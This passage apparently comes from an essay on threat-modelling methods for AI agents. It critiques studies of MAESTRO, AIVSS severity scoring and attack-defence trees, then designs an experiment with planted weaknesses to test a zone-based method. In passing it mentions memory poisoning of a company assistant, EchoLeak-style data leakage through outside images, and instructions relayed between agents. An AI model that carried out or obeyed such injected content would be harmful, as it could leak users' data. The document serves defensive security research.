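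Zambare and colleagues consider STRIDE inadequate for such systems, but they did not test it. An analyst using STRIDE would probably find both problems, because the first is denial of service against a process and the second is tampering with a data store. The attacks show that the prototype was vulnerable, but not that an analyst needed MAESTRO to find the vulnerabilities. The researchers also edited the history file by hand, so they skipped the most important step in an attack on the company assistant, in which a stranger gets false text into memory without access to the file.

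The second attack also casts doubt on the ratings. Before the test, the researchers gave this threat the lowest rating for ease of exploitation, which put its risk score at 9. After the test, they described it as a low-effort attack. Changing that rating from 1 to 3 would raise the score to 27, the same as the top threat's.

The layer labels were also inconsistent. The paper assigns each of its ten threats to a main layer in two tables, and the layers differ for four of them. For example, one table puts a compromised supplier in the security and compliance layer, while the other puts it in the data layer. If one team can't place its own threats consistently, a company should be careful about comparing layers across teams.

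### Agreement on severity and understanding of attack trees

People may agree more easily on how severe a threat is, at least when someone has already described it. Aviv and colleagues had eight people from universities and industry rate 25 of their threats with OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The score combines two numbers from 0 to 10:

AIVSS = 0.97 × (CVSS + AARS) / 2

CVSS is a standard severity score for software flaws. AARS adds up ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten features that can make an attack on an agent worse, such as memory or tool use. The factor 0.97 applies because the researchers had demonstrated the attacks but not seen them in real use. For example, a CVSS of 8.3 and an AARS of 6.5 give an AIVSS of 7.2, which is just inside the "high" band.

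The raters' answers led to the same band as the original score in 111 of 120 cases. This is encouraging, but the bands are wide. "Medium" runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so two scores can differ by almost three points and still count as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the study's statistics for agreement, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, but with so few threats the plausible range was 0.52 to 0.98. The raters also worked from threats that the researchers had written out, so the test didn't measure whether they would have found the same threats on their own.

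In *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*, Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can understand attack-defence trees, which add the defender's countermeasures to an ordinary attack tree. The 25 participants understood them well, and the researchers describe their study as the first to support this with evidence. That makes trees a reasonable way to explain an attack to colleagues. The result doesn't show that drawing a tree helps people find attacks, or that they would notice a misplaced AND like the one in Schneider's tree for stolen credentials.

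The student experiments of 2018 and 2022 measured which threats people found using STRIDE, but the systems they analysed were not AI agents. The 2018 experiment showed a clear advantage for checking one element at a time and the 2022 experiment did not, so a single experiment favouring a newer method would not be strong evidence that the method is better.

### An experiment that would test zones

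None of these studies includes a zone method. To test one, researchers could build the company assistant, plant weaknesses in it, and confirm each one by attacking the assistant. Some weaknesses should take several steps to exploit, such as one that lets a false note cause a contract to leak a week later. Others should be simple faults that no attack path would reveal, such as a missing log or spending limit. The list of planted weaknesses would then be an answer key that doesn't depend on STRIDE, MAESTRO or zones.

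Experienced analysts would each get the same diagram, the same time and the same short lesson on prompt injection. The researchers would assign them at random to three groups:

| Group | Method | What a comparison with the previous group tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | STRIDE on each element | – |
| 2 | STRIDE, then tracing attack paths | Whether tracing paths helps |
| 3 | STRIDE, then tracing attack paths with the five zones | Whether zones add anything to the paths |

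If only the zone group had the lesson, the lesson's effect could be mistaken for an effect of the zones. Schneider's full method also includes MAESTRO and the OWASP guidance, so the experiment would have to leave both out or give them to every group.

Scorers who didn't know which group an analyst belonged to would separately record the individual weaknesses, complete attack paths and false alarms in each analyst's work. The researchers could then install the controls each analyst recommended within a fixed budget and repeat the attacks. The results of the repeated attacks matter most, because blocking outside images stops an attack like EchoLeak even if the analyst who recommended the block never described the attack.

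The experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose a fraction p₁ of one group and p₂ of another find a particular attack path. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If zones raised the share from 30% to 60%, about 40 analysts per group would be enough to detect the difference. If they raised it from 40% to 60%, each group would need about 95, or nearly 300 people in all. The 2018 experiment had 110 students, but they worked in teams, so it had far fewer separate results to compare. Giving each analyst several attack paths to find would help, but less than adding analysts, because someone who finds one path is more likely to find the next.

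The researchers should also repeat the test on a system with several agents. The company assistant has nothing in Zone 5, so testing it can't show whether that zone helps analysts notice instructions passing from one agent to another.
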